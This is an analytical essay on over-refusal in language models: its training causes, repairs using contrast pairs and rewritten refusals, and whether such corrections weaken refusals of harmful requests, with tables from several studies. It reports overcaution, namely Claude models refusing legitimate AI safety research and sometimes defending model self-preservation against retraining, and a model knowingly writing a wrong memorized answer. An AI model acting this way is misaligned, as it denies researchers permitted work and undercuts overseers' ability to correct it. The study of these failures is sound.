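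That remains a guess, because the study reports no measurements of over-refusal. Teaching a model why some requests are dangerous could help it recognize those that aren't, but it could also make the model more hesitant in general. In a randomly chosen example from the advice dataset, a security architect for a power grid asks what threshold to set for automated defenses. The assistant offers a lot of useful analysis but declines to recommend a number, on the grounds that people with more knowledge of the grid should decide. That may be wise for a power grid, but a model that learned to withhold recommendations in general would have a new form of over-refusal, which tests for blackmail would not detect.

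### Refusals to help with AI safety research

Developers rarely say publicly what in training caused a particular refusal. Refusals to assist with AI safety research are among the best documented, but their source is unknown. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company. (AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute.) It looked for sabotage and found none, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to do the work. The older Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 rarely refused.

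The purpose of the research made the most difference. The two models refused far more often when it aimed, for instance, to reduce a model's self-preservation or its tendency to report users to the authorities than when it aimed to improve performance in math. Whether they would be changing themselves or another model made no overall difference. They sometimes argued that self-preservation can be valid, or that humans should approve changes to a model's training. The objection about human approval is reasonable in some circumstances, so some refusals may not have been over-refusals. The simulation's instructions were to convince the models that the task was against their interests, which also pushed them toward refusing.

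The problem also occurred outside simulations. Souly and colleagues once asked Sonnet 4.5 to format text describing their test scenarios, and it refused, giving as its reason that the research involved deception.

Anthropic reproduced such refusals with its own set of reasonable research requests. According to its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, the new model refused 14% of them, down from around 60% for the 4.5 models. Anthropic attributes the refusals to the wording of the requests. People who try to misuse a model often justify their requests in advance or at length, and so do honest researchers. In one example, a user asked for help making safety tests more realistic so that models couldn't recognize them as tests. Internal features associated with harm and deception were active while the model was still processing the request, which suggests that it represented the task as harmful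 from the start rather than inventing an excuse afterward.

The results of a small experiment are consistent with this. The forum post *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* reports that adding those words to a harmless paraphrasing task made some Claude and Gemini models refuse it more often.

Anthropic identifies a refusal trigger but doesn't say which examples or rewards taught the model to associate justification with misuse, or which change to its training brought the rate down. Claude Fable also has deliberate limits on helping to build frontier language models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that the line between such work and safety research is unclear, so some of Fable's refusals of safety research may come from those limits instead.

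The same report does link another odd behavior to a reward. During training, Opus 4.6 sometimes calculated one answer to a math problem but kept writing another. In one case it worked out that the area of a triangle was 24, then repeatedly wrote 48 and blamed a demon. Training had rewarded the model for answering 48 because the answer key was wrong. Anthropic often saw this pattern on problems with wrong answer keys, and its analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that the model had memorized the wrong answer. The link is convincing, partly because the faulty reward was for the same problem the model struggled with. The model also sometimes avoided tedious work such as counting by hand, which could be a spurious aversion, but the report gives no cause.

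The research refusals became common in Anthropic's 4.5 models. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic substantially revised its safety training between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, so the revision may have caused them. One possible cause is the set of training scenarios in which an assistant resists temptation, because some of them involve sabotaging research. But these scenarios can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.5 also refused, and the only released Anthropic models trained on them were Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic already tests suspected causes by training models with and without a particular environment. Doing this for each part of the revised safety training, and counting refusals of legitimate research requests, could show which part was responsible.

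## Correcting refusals with contrasting and rewritten examples

The third premise is that if a model learned a bad refusal from written examples, changing the examples and training again removes it. A developer can delete refusals, add contrast examples or rewrite the responses, and the best choice depends on what is wrong with the data.

Deleting refusals should work if they caused the overbroad refusals and the remaining data doesn't teach the same habit. Adding contrast examples, which pair helpful answers with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, should work if the existing refusals are correct but nothing in the data shows the model when not to refuse. Rewriting keeps each prompt and replaces its response. This makes sense if the original response is a mistake, such as declining to list insults, or a correct refusal whose wording teaches the wrong lesson.

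The toy model suggested that deleting refusals only makes a model less cautious in general, while contrast examples help it tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Real models seem to behave similarly. Deleting selected refusals has so far helped modestly, but the 248 examples matched to refusal triggers made a large difference.

### Pairs that share a subject

A contrast example is most informative when it differs from a harmful prompt only in what the user wants. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues tested such pairs in *Safety for Whom?* (2026). They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but answer other questions about politics. Training it only on refusals of harmful political prompts raised its refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts from 2% to 74%, though most of those prompts are unrelated to politics.

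The researchers then turned each harmful training prompt into a pair, with one request to refuse and one on the same topic to answer. They tested the model on 1,539 pairs built from a separate collection of prompts. Adding the training pairs cut refusals of the harmless requests from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. Youden's J therefore rose from 0.59 to 0.84. The datasets they compared were not perfectly matched, so the pairing may not account for all of the improvement.

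When López-Ávila and colleagues replaced helpful answers from another model with Qwen's own, over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%. Training a model on its own answers changes its weights less, which may be why it had fewer side effects.

A model can't supply good answers to prompts that it always refuses. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) collects a model's answers to harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks (tricks for getting around safety training), such as elaborate role-play. It samples four responses to each prompt, keeps one that isn't a refusal, and drops the prompt if all four are refusals. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this kept 91% of the prompts. The model refused 17.5% of the time, so the 9% of prompts that it refused all four times account for about half of its refusals. Contrast examples are most needed for those prompts, but a developer would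 have to get the answers from a person or another model.

### FalseReject

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, produced 15,000 contrast examples for training and 1,100 test prompts, covering 44 subjects from self-harm to legal advice. They generated the prompts in four steps:

1. Llama 3.1 405B listed the people, places, objects and concepts in harmful prompts from existing safety datasets.
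2. One model used each list to write a prompt that looked dangerous but was harmless. A second model judged whether the prompt was really unsafe, and the first used its feedback to write a more deceptive version.
3. Four other models tried to answer, and the prompt survived only if at least one of them refused.
4. Another check confirmed that the prompt was harmless.

Human annotators also checked the test prompts. For the training prompts, a language model wrote responses with a fixed structure. Each response distinguishes safe and unsafe readings of the request, answers the safe reading in detail, explains the concerns about the unsafe one, and ends with a summary and a reminder to be careful. A second version for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, used responses from DeepSeek-R1.

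The researchers ran the test prompts on 29 models available in early 2025. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully answered fewer than half of the prompts, while DeepSeek-R1 fully answered 87.5%. Larger models did not reliably answer more prompts. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights fully answered 78.4%, compared with 56.3% for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. Models also differed in which prompts they refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused only about 67% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, which suggests that refusals depended on each model's training as well as on the prompts.

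To test the training data, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned base models on about 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 from FalseReject. They scored the models with a "useful safety rate," which counts safe partial answers on all prompts, full answers on harmless prompts, and refusals on harmful ones.

| Model and general data | FalseReject examples | Harmless: OR-Bench hard subset | Harmless: FalseReject test | Harmful: SORRY-Bench |
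|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary | No | 53.3% | 65.5% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary | Yes | 77.5% | 99.2% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary | No | 44.6% | 57.4% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary | Yes | 64.7% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, reasoning | No | 97.8% | 96.7% | 44.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, reasoning | Yes | 99.9% | 100% | 96.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning | No | 98.3% | 97.3% | 32.9% |
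| Llama 3 8B, reasoning | Yes | 100% | 100% | 97.8% |

With ordinary general data, the contrast examples reduced over-refusal without making the models less safe. The models also resisted jailbreaks slightly better. Over-refusal fell more on FalseReject's own test than on OR-Bench (34 points against 24 for Qwen, and 41 against 20 for Llama), so part of what the models learned was probably specific to prompts generated the way FalseReject's were.

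The results for reasoning models are harder to interpret. The FalseReject examples contain only harmless prompts, yet training on them made these models stop helping with harmful ones. The models may have learned to give the same careful, structured response to anything that sounds alarming. A safe partial answer counts as a success on both kinds of prompt, so a model that always gave one would score 100% on both without distinguishing between them. Such a response suits an ambiguous question, but a programmer who wants to kill a Python process doesn't need a discussion of unsafe interpretations. Counting full and partial answers separately would show how often hedged answers replaced refusals.

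### Separating the prompts before teaching refusals

Models usually learn from the responses in contrast examples, but *Discern Truth from Falsehood* proposes contrastive refinement, which first trains the model on the prompts alone. Refusals spread between prompts with similar gradients, as described earlier, so this stage is meant to make harmful and harmless prompts less similar before the model learns any refusals.

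The method uses 250 safe prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts from another dataset. It compares the prompts' hidden states at a middle layer, and trains the model to make them more similar within each set and less similar between the sets. The objective is an existing function called Circle loss. In its standard form, s is the similarity of a pair from different sets, s′ is the similarity of a pair from the same set, and the loss is

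log(1 + Σ e^(γa(s − m)) × Σ e^(−γb(s′ − 1 + m)))

where a = max(0, s + m) and b = max(0, 1 + m − s′). The researchers set m to 0.25 and γ to 16. A harmful and a harmless prompt with a similarity of 0.9 get a weight a of 1.15, while a pair with a similarity of 0.1 gets only 0.35. Training therefore concentrates on the prompts that the model confuses most.

During this stage, the layers after the middle one stay frozen, and a small extra loss term helps preserve the model's general ability. Ordinary safety training follows, with 20,000 general examples and 1,000 refusals. The table compares this procedure with safety training alone and with safety training that includes the same XSTest prompts as ordinary contrast examples.

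| Model | Training | XSTest safe prompts answered | OR-Bench hard prompts answered | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Safety training | 73% | 72% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | With contrast examples | 75% | 69% | 77% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | After contrastive refinement | 98% | 83% | 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Safety training | 66% | 34% | 95% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | With contrast examples | 74% | 53% | 95% |
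| Qwen 2.5 7B | After contrastive refinement | 93% | 71% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | Safety training | 79% | 59% | 93% |
| Llama 3 8B | With contrast examples | 84% | 59% | 91% |
| Llama 3 8B | After contrastive refinement | 93% | 85% | 91% |

The XSTest results are weak evidence of improvement, because the models were trained on those prompts. But the models also improved on OR-Bench, and their safety scores fell by at most 2 points. Llama 3 lost some general ability, as its accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 45% to 39%.

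It's less clear that contrastive refinement is better than contrast examples. The 250 contrast examples made up only about 1% of the data in ordinary training, while the contrastive stage trained almost entirely on the two sets of prompts. A fairer comparison would give the contrast examples their own training stage. The two sets also came from different sources, so the model could have told them apart partly by style. Using XSTest's own unsafe prompts, which closely match its safe ones, would have made that harder.

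### Refusing without the apology

*Refuse without Refusal* changes the wording of the refusals, whereas contrast examples add to the data and leave the refusals as they are. Most refusals in Bianchi and colleagues' dataset begin with a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that," followed by a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. The study used a language model to separate these two parts in 256 examples. It then trained base models on different versions of the responses, always with the same prompts and 1,024 general examples.

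A model trained only on rationales can still refuse. When asked how to blow up a house, it gave no instructions and responded that this is illegal and could kill people. It did give instructions for blowing up a balloon, while the model trained on both parts responded with an apology and a warning about handling balloons. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B complied with prompts from two harmless and two harmful test sets.

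| Responses in the safety data | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock statement, then rationale | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock statement only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Rationale, then stock statement | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
| One of 15 varied statements, then rationale | 55% | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 44% | 46% | 2% | 4% |
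| Rationale only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Rationale that doesn't name the request | 66% | 60% | 3% | 2% |
| Rationale that names the request | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

Removing the stock statement raised compliance on XSTest from 39% to 71%, and naming the requested action in the rationale raised it to 80%. One such rationale begins "Counterfeiting money is illegal" rather than "This kind of behavior is illegal." Compliance on MaliciousInstruct rose from 2% to 6% with the first change and 5% with the second, but that test has only 100 prompts. When GPT-5.1 judged the same comparison, the rates were 0%, 2% and 1%.

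Mistral, Gemma and Qwen models showed the same pattern, as did Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Response length doesn't explain the pattern. Llama complied with 74% of the XSTest prompts after training on rationales cut to one sentence, which were about as long as the stock statements.

Omitting the statement also changed the effect of adding more safety data. Increasing the number of stock refusals from 256 to 2,048 sharply reduced Llama's compliance on XSTest, as described earlier. With rationales alone, the same increase reduced it only from 71% to 70%. More safety data therefore doesn't have to cause much more over-refusal, although Qwen's compliance still fell from 65% to 54% with rationales alone.

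Four tests that include jailbreaks found no loss of safety. Llama complied with an average of 20% of the requests in these tests after training on rationales alone, 21% after training on both parts, and 25% after training on stock statements alone. The averages for Mistral were 15%, 16% and 27%. Training on rationales that name the request gave the best results on harmless prompts, but the study didn't run these four tests on models trained that way, so their resistance to jailbreaks is unknown.

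The size of the improvement depends partly on a strict definition of compliance. On harmless prompts, the judge counted any response with a disclaimer as a refusal, even if it went on to answer. A model trained to apologize first would therefore lose points even when its answers were useful. The judge's decisions agreed well with those of human evaluators, who were following similarly strict instructions. All the experimental versions did slightly worse than Meta's released version of Llama 3.1 8B, which complied with 85% of the XSTest prompts and 4% of MaliciousInstruct.

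Removing the statement may also have corrected mistakes in the data, but this can't account for most of the improvement, because adding "Thank you for asking!" to the same answers brought XSTest compliance down to 44%. One example of a possible mistake is the original response to a training prompt about the consequences of putting a fork in the microwave. It declines, then explains that the metal can cause sparks and start a fire, which is a good answer without the first sentence.

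### Why a stock opening could matter

The result with "Thank you for asking!" is surprising because the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Like "I'm sorry", though, it opened every response to a harmful training prompt. A model can predict a fixed opening without understanding the request, as long as it detects some sign that the prompt belongs to the harmful group. A word like "kill" may be enough. After writing the opening, the model continues with the warning.

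A rationale that names the request is harder to produce from a surface cue alone. To begin a refusal with "Counterfeiting money is illegal," the model has to represent what the user is asking for. To refuse a request to kill a Python process in the same way, it would have to write that stopping a program is illegal or dangerous, which its pretraining makes very unlikely.

Measurements of the models fit this explanation. *Refuse without Refusal* calculated the entropy of the first token, which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token and rises as the probability spreads over more. On AdvBench, the entropy was 0.04 for Llama trained on both parts and 1.11 for Llama trained on rationales. On XSTest's safe prompts, it was 0.25 and 0.84, respectively. The researchers also blanked out one word of the prompt at a time to see which words affected the entropy most. For the model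 trained on both parts, they classified the most influential words as risky in 61% of the XSTest prompts they inspected and as relevant to the meaning in 9%. For the model trained on rationales, they classified them as relevant in 99%.

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) found that models learn a fixed refusal much as they learn an arbitrary fixed sentence. After about 100 training steps, a model reproduced either one almost perfectly on new harmful prompts. At the start of training, both produced gradients more than seven times as large as those from responses written for each prompt. But the study was mainly about whether safety training survives later fine-tuning, not about over-refusal.

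Another experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* provides the most direct evidence for the role of surface cues. The researchers chose five words (drug, kill, money, steal and shoot) and trained five versions of each model on the same 256 harmful prompts. In each version's training data, only the responses to the roughly 51 prompts containing one particular word began with a stock statement. The researchers then tested each version on 50 harmless prompts for each word.

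For Llama, adding stock statements to the "shoot" examples cut compliance on harmless "shoot" prompts from 88% to 72%, while the other four versions stayed at 88% or 90%. For "kill," compliance fell only from 82% to 76%, a difference of three prompts. But across four models and five words, compliance on prompts with a given word was lowest in the version that had stock statements for that word, except for two ties.

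This supports the first premise better than the experiments described earlier do. If models learned the same general caution from all refusals, it shouldn't matter which 51 prompts had the stock statements. The refusals also had some general effect, since compliance on "money" prompts fell from 60% to 42% in every Llama version that targeted a different word. Murray and colleagues found a similar mix of causes with the invention questions.

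The stock statement affects compliance even without further training, because a model also continues patterns it sees in its prompt. Given a few example exchanges, a Llama base model complied with 52% of XSTest questions when the example refusals had both a stock statement and a rationale, and 81% when they had only rationales.

### Corrections while the model runs

A developer who can't retrain a model can still try to prevent a refusal when a request arrives. In *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), Yuan, Nie and colleagues first used SHAP to identify the words that triggered a refusal. SHAP estimates a word's contribution by comparing the model's output with and without it in many combinations of the other words. In 82% of cases, it picked out the word the researchers had marked as sensitive.

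They then tried three corrections: telling the model to ignore the word, having a language model rephrase the request, and reducing the model's attention to the word. The table shows the results for two of the four Llama models they tested.

| Model | Correction | Safe prompts answered | Unsafe prompts answered | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | None | 86.8% | 28.5% | 0.58 |
| Llama 2 13B | Ignore the word | 92.1% | 30.5% | 0.62 |
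| Llama 2 13B | Rephrase | 97.5% | 32.0% | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 13B | Reduce attention | 96.4% | 44.0% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 91.6% | 68.5% | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ignore the word | 93.0% | 71.0% | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rephrase | 98.7% | 70.0% | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reduce attention | 96.0% | 71.5% | 0.25 |

Every correction made every model answer more harmless and harmful prompts. Rephrasing worked best, raising J in three of the four models. Reducing attention lowered J in three of the four because it weakened justified refusals more than mistaken ones. This risk is predictable because a word that triggers mistaken refusals may also be the best evidence that a harmful request is harmful.

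Other methods edit the internal directions associated with refusal as the model runs, and *EmoRSS* (2026) compares several of them. All of these corrections leave the learned association in place, so the refusal returns when the developer turns them off. They can still add to the effect of a correction made in training. In *Refuse without Refusal*, a method that adjusts the probabilities of the model's next words raised XSTest compliance from 80% to 86% for Llama trained on rationales that name the request. It also raised compliance on MaliciousInstruct from 5% to 9%.

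### A worked repair

Yuan and colleagues describe a model refusing to explain the history of the Taliban. In their tests, Qwen2-VL fully refused 48% of harmless questions about events such as the Srebrenica massacre, and DeepSeek-Coder refused 20%. Suppose a developer's policy allows questions like these, but its model refuses 60% of those about historical extremist groups, and the developer has already ruled out the system prompt and the classifiers as causes.

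The developer first finds out what triggers the refusals by asking the model how the Ku Klux Klan recruited members in the 1920s, then how the Boy Scouts did. If the model refuses only the question about the Klan, the name matters. If it refuses both, the word "recruited" may be the trigger. Suppose the name is the trigger in most cases.

The developer then searches the fine-tuning data for refusals that mention extremist groups and finds 120. Fifteen refuse ordinary history questions, which the policy allows, so the developer replaces those responses with answers. The other 105 correctly refuse requests for propaganda or help with attacks. Deleting them would remove useful safety training, so the developer keeps the prompts, rewrites the refusals and adds contrast examples.

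One of the correct refusals responds to the prompt "Write a leaflet that will persuade people in my town to join the Ku Klux Klan." A harmless counterpart is "How did the Ku Klux Klan persuade people to join in the 1920s?" The response to this one should answer the question, and could begin, "The Klan paid recruiters a share of each new member's fee. It presented itself as a patriotic Protestant club and stirred up fear of Catholics, Jews, immigrants and Black Americans."

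The original refusal of the leaflet is "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that request." The developer rewrites it as "A leaflet recruiting for the Klan would promote a group with a long history of terrorizing and murdering people, and could put some of your neighbors in danger. If you're studying its propaganda, I can explain how its leaflets worked." The new version identifies the requested leaflet and has no stock opening. The other rewritten refusals should begin differently, or this wording could become a stock opening too.

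The harmful prompt in this pair begins with "Write" and the harmless one with "How," so a model could learn to refuse any prompt that starts with "Write" and ignore the rest. The developer should add pairs with the wording reversed, such as a harmless request to write a museum label for a Klan leaflet and a harmful question about how to get one's neighbors to join the Klan.

To test for memorization, the developer keeps some groups, such as the Shining Path and the Red Brigades, out of the new training examples. The table shows invented refusal rates for three possible outcomes.

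| Test prompts | Before the repair | Model memorized the examples | Model learned that "How" is safe | Model learned the distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless questions from the new training data | 60% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmless "How" questions about new groups | 60% | 57% | 5% | 5% |
| Harmless "Write" requests about new groups | 60% | 58% | 61% | 6% |
| Harmful "How" questions about new groups | 95% | 95% | 40% | 94% |

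All three outcomes would look like successes if the developer tested the model only on the training questions. The developer should also ask some of the questions late in long conversations. In one of Yuan and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 fully answered about 70% of prompts over the first 5 turns of a conversation but only 56% over 20 turns. The training should also include a retain set to preserve behavior unrelated to extremist groups.

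Even the best outcome wouldn't show which change was responsible. The developer could test this by training one version with only the 15 mistaken refusals replaced, one with only the rewritten refusals, and one with only the contrast examples. A fourth could replace the contrast examples with the same number of helpful answers about unrelated history. If that version improved just as much, the model needed more helpful data in general, and the developer didn't need to search for particular examples.

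## Whether correction weakens refusals of harmful requests

The fourth premise is that the model still refuses harmful requests after the correction. Suppose the developer in the last section has stopped the model from refusing history questions about extremist groups. The model might now write the recruitment leaflet that it used to refuse. It might still refuse the leaflet but start helping with an unrelated harmful request, such as breaking into computers. Or it might refuse both requests when someone asks plainly, but comply more readily than before when someone presents them as part of a novel. A test for one of these failures can easily miss the other two.

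### Removing refusals in one domain

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, trained two models to stop refusing harmful requests in one domain, then measured the effect on others. The target domain was either cybersecurity or "safety," which covers prompts about physical danger. In some versions, the researchers added a retain set of ordinary helpful answers and refusals from the other domains, to preserve the rest of the model's behavior. The table shows refusal rates, including those on XSTest, which the study used to measure over-refusal.

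| Model and change | Cybersecurity | Safety | Bias | Toxicity | Privacy | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, original | 67% | 94% | 96.5% | 100% | 28% | 42% |
| Cybersecurity refusals removed | 6% | 64% | 94.5% | 99% | 28% | 44.5% |
| Safety refusals removed | 10% | 37% | 39.5% | 96.5% | 9.5% | 34.5% |
| Safety refusals removed, with retain set | 69.5% | 41% | 56.5% | 94% | 18% | 38% |
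| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 32% | 51.5% |
| Cybersecurity refusals removed | 10% | 91% | 94.5% | 100% | 32% | 47% |
| Safety refusals removed | 13% | 18% | 62% | 71% | 25% | 10.5% |
| Safety refusals removed, with retain set | 55% | 16% | 70% | 83% | 25% | 18% |

Removing Mistral's cybersecurity refusals cut its safety refusals from 94% to 64%, while Qwen's fell by only 7 points. Removing safety refusals reduced cybersecurity refusals much more. Both models then refused almost as few cybersecurity requests as they did when the researchers targeted those refusals directly.

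Mistral's fall from 96.5% to 39.5% in the bias column is worse than a loss of refusals, because it means the model gave biased answers to most of the questions. A typical question is which of two people of different religions probably planted a bomb, when the text gives no clue. A response counts as a refusal unless the judge finds it biased or toxic, so "it's unclear" counts as one.

Making a model less safe did not reliably make it less overcautious, either. When Mistral lost its cybersecurity refusals, its refusal rate on XSTest rose slightly, from 42% to 44.5%. But these figures are hard to interpret because an older Mistral model fully refused only 0.8% of the suite's safe prompts in Röttger and colleagues' tests. Part of the difference may come from the judge's instructions to count a harmless answer to a harmful question as a refusal. If the judge misclassified a safe question as harmful,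 it could mark a good answer as a refusal.

The retain set fully restored Mistral's cybersecurity refusals but brought its bias score back only to 56.5%, even though the set drew equally on each domain. For Qwen, it restored about half of the lost cybersecurity refusals. When the researchers combined a retain set with a different training method, Mistral's cybersecurity refusals rose above their original level, to 99%. Including a domain in the retain set therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will keep its original behavior there.

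Mushtaq and colleagues also looked for a way to predict the damage. Before removing any refusals, they found a direction for each targeted domain in Mistral's fifth layer and compared it with the model's hidden states on prompts from the other domains. The cybersecurity direction was most similar to the safety prompts, while the safety direction overlapped with every other domain, and the damage followed the same pattern. Two interventions are too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern holds, developers could use it to decide which domains to test most thoroughly.

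These experiments give only a rough upper limit on the risk of a careful correction, because the researchers set out to remove warranted refusals and succeeded. A developer correcting over-refusal wants to keep those refusals, and would normally train on examples of them alongside the new helpful answers. Both models have only about 7 billion weights, so larger ones may behave differently.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals too

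Training can weaken refusals of harmful requests even when every example is harmless. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 ordinary instructions and answers, and the share of harmful requests that drew unsafe responses rose from 6% to 75%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it rose from 7% to 64%. The training also lowered Llama's score on a broad test of knowledge from 69% to 55%, but it weakened refusals far more.

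The unsafe response rate depended heavily on the amount and kind of training. When the researchers trained only a small number of added weights, a common way to fine-tune, Llama's rate was 2% after 100 examples and 45% after 5,000. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that this kind of training can weaken refusals even when the data is grade-school math, though less than harmful data does. The paper's method, which restricts how training can change the model's internal representations, preserved more of the refusals.

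One explanation is that some harmless examples resemble harmful ones inside the model, so learning to answer them also teaches it to answer harmful requests. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) instead examines the similarity between the later training data and the data that originally taught the model to refuse. The researchers built safety datasets of equal size that were more or less similar to the later data, and found that attack success rates were up to 10.33% higher when the two were similar. This complicates correcting over-refusal, because contrast examples are supposed to resemble harmful prompts.

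Similarity can't be the whole explanation, however. Guo and colleagues ranked harmless examples by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful ones, and trained Llama on the 100 that matched least. The model then gave unsafe responses 53% of the time, compared with 76% after training on random examples. With another ranking method, the rate was 67%. Choosing dissimilar examples helped, but most of the damage remained.

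Guo and colleagues think that the damaged model still recognizes harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. In one version of Llama, starting each response with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut unsafe responses from 60% to 2%, although the phrase contains no information about what is harmful. In another version, it cut them only from 86% to 35%. Copying the final layer's activations from the undamaged model into the damaged one restored 97% of its preference for refusing. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because those activations almost completely determine the next word, wherever the damage occurred.

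Training on 10 refusals of harmful requests was enough to repair the damage from 100 harmless examples, and 50 refusals were enough after 5,000. But the researchers then measured only safety and general ability, not over-refusal, which the model might have relearned just as quickly.

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the closest test of the fourth premise, found that training a model to answer harmless prompts it refuses can also make it answer harmful ones, but only under certain conditions. Correcting a model with only helpful answers is therefore risky. Including refusals of similar but harmful requests should reduce the risk. The matched pairs of political requests described earlier sharply reduced over-refusal and only slightly weakened warranted refusals.

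### Why a local change spreads

*Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues) defines "fine-tuning spillover" as a change in a model's outputs on prompts that the fine-tuning was not meant to affect. The paper proves that some spillover is unavoidable when the same weight changes affect both the training examples and the other prompts.

The toy model from earlier shows why. Its weights for harmful intent and for the word "kill" are both 0.4, so a harmless "kill" prompt has a refusal score of 0.4 and a harmful one has a score of 0.8. Suppose a developer fine-tunes it, this time with no penalty on large weights, until the harmless prompt scores 0. The word "kill" is the only feature in that prompt, so training lowers its weight to 0 and leaves the weight for harmful intent unchanged. The harmful prompt's score falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

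The developer could also add the harmful prompt to the training data as a retain set, with its original score of 0.8 as the target. Training then sets the weight for harmful intent to 0.8 and the weight for "kill" to 0. The harmless prompt still scores 0, but the harmful one keeps its score of 0.8. This correction is safer, even though the weights move farther than without the retain set, by 0.57 instead of 0.4. Keeping a model close to its starting point therefore does not guarantee that it will still refuse harmful requests.

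For models trained to minimize squared error on a few examples, Awasthi and colleagues prove that

spillover ≥ c × (γr/s)²

Spillover here is half the average squared change in the outputs on other prompts, and r is the size of the model's initial error on the fine-tuning examples. The number s is the most that a step of length 1 in the weights can change the outputs on those examples. The overlap, γ, is the smallest typical change in the outputs on other prompts when the weights move a step of length 1 in a direction the fine-tuning examples can push them. The constant c doesn't depend on the data. In the first version of the toy correction, γ and s are both 1 and r is 0.4. With c equal to ½, the formula gives 0.08, which is exactly half the square of the harmful prompt's 0.4-point drop.

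The theorem covers any change, including good ones. In the version with the retain set, the score of a harmful prompt that doesn't contain "kill" rises from 0.4 to 0.8, which counts as spillover but makes the model safer. The proof also assumes that the weights stay close to their starting values, and its guarantee weakens as the number of training examples grows, while a real correction may use hundreds or thousands of examples.

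Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on linear models and small neural networks. Penalizing changes to the weights made those changes smaller, but large overlap still produced large spillover. They also found that outputs could change more on inputs farther from the training data. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues' finding that misbehavior fades with distance, but the two studies measured distance differently. The distant inputs in the spillover experiment also contained larger numbers, which by itself makes a linear model's outputs change more. Awasthi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet confirmed the theory in language models.

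### Could the tests have detected a rise?

Several corrections seem to have avoided these problems. In the FalseReject experiments, Zhang and colleagues found no loss of safety on harmful prompts or under several kinds of jailbreak. Xue and colleagues report a better trade-off than earlier methods, although more attacks succeeded than with general training data. But FalseReject and *Refuse without Refusal* started from base models, so they compared ways of training a new assistant rather than correcting a finished one.

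Finding no clear rise in harmful answers is reassuring only if the test could have detected one. Suppose a model answers a share p of harmful requests. The chance that it answers none of n independent test prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a perfect score leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

One analysis in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* uses 300 toxic prompts. A model that refuses all 300 could still answer about one harmful request in 100, because a test of that size is too small to rule out so low a rate.

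Comparing two models takes many more prompts. To detect a rise from p₁ to p₂, each model needs approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real rise (80% power). For a rise from 1% to 2%, n is 7.84 × 0.0295/0.0001, or about 2,300 prompts per model. The table shows the results of both formulas for tests of different sizes.

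| Harmful prompts per model | Highest plausible rate after no failures | Smallest rise from 1% that the test would usually detect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | To about 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | To about 5% |
| 520 | 0.6% | To about 3.6% |
| 2,300 | 0.13% | To about 2% |

MaliciousInstruct has 100 prompts and AdvBench has 520, so neither would reliably detect a rise in compliance from 1% to 2%, though larger rises can still show up. In *Refuse without Refusal*, removing the stock statement raised Mistral's compliance from 1% to 4% on AdvBench and from 0% to 6% on MaliciousInstruct. If the study used all the prompts in both sets, neither rise is likely to be due to chance. So the correction probably made Mistral slightly less safe on direct requests, even though its average under jailbreaks hardly changed.

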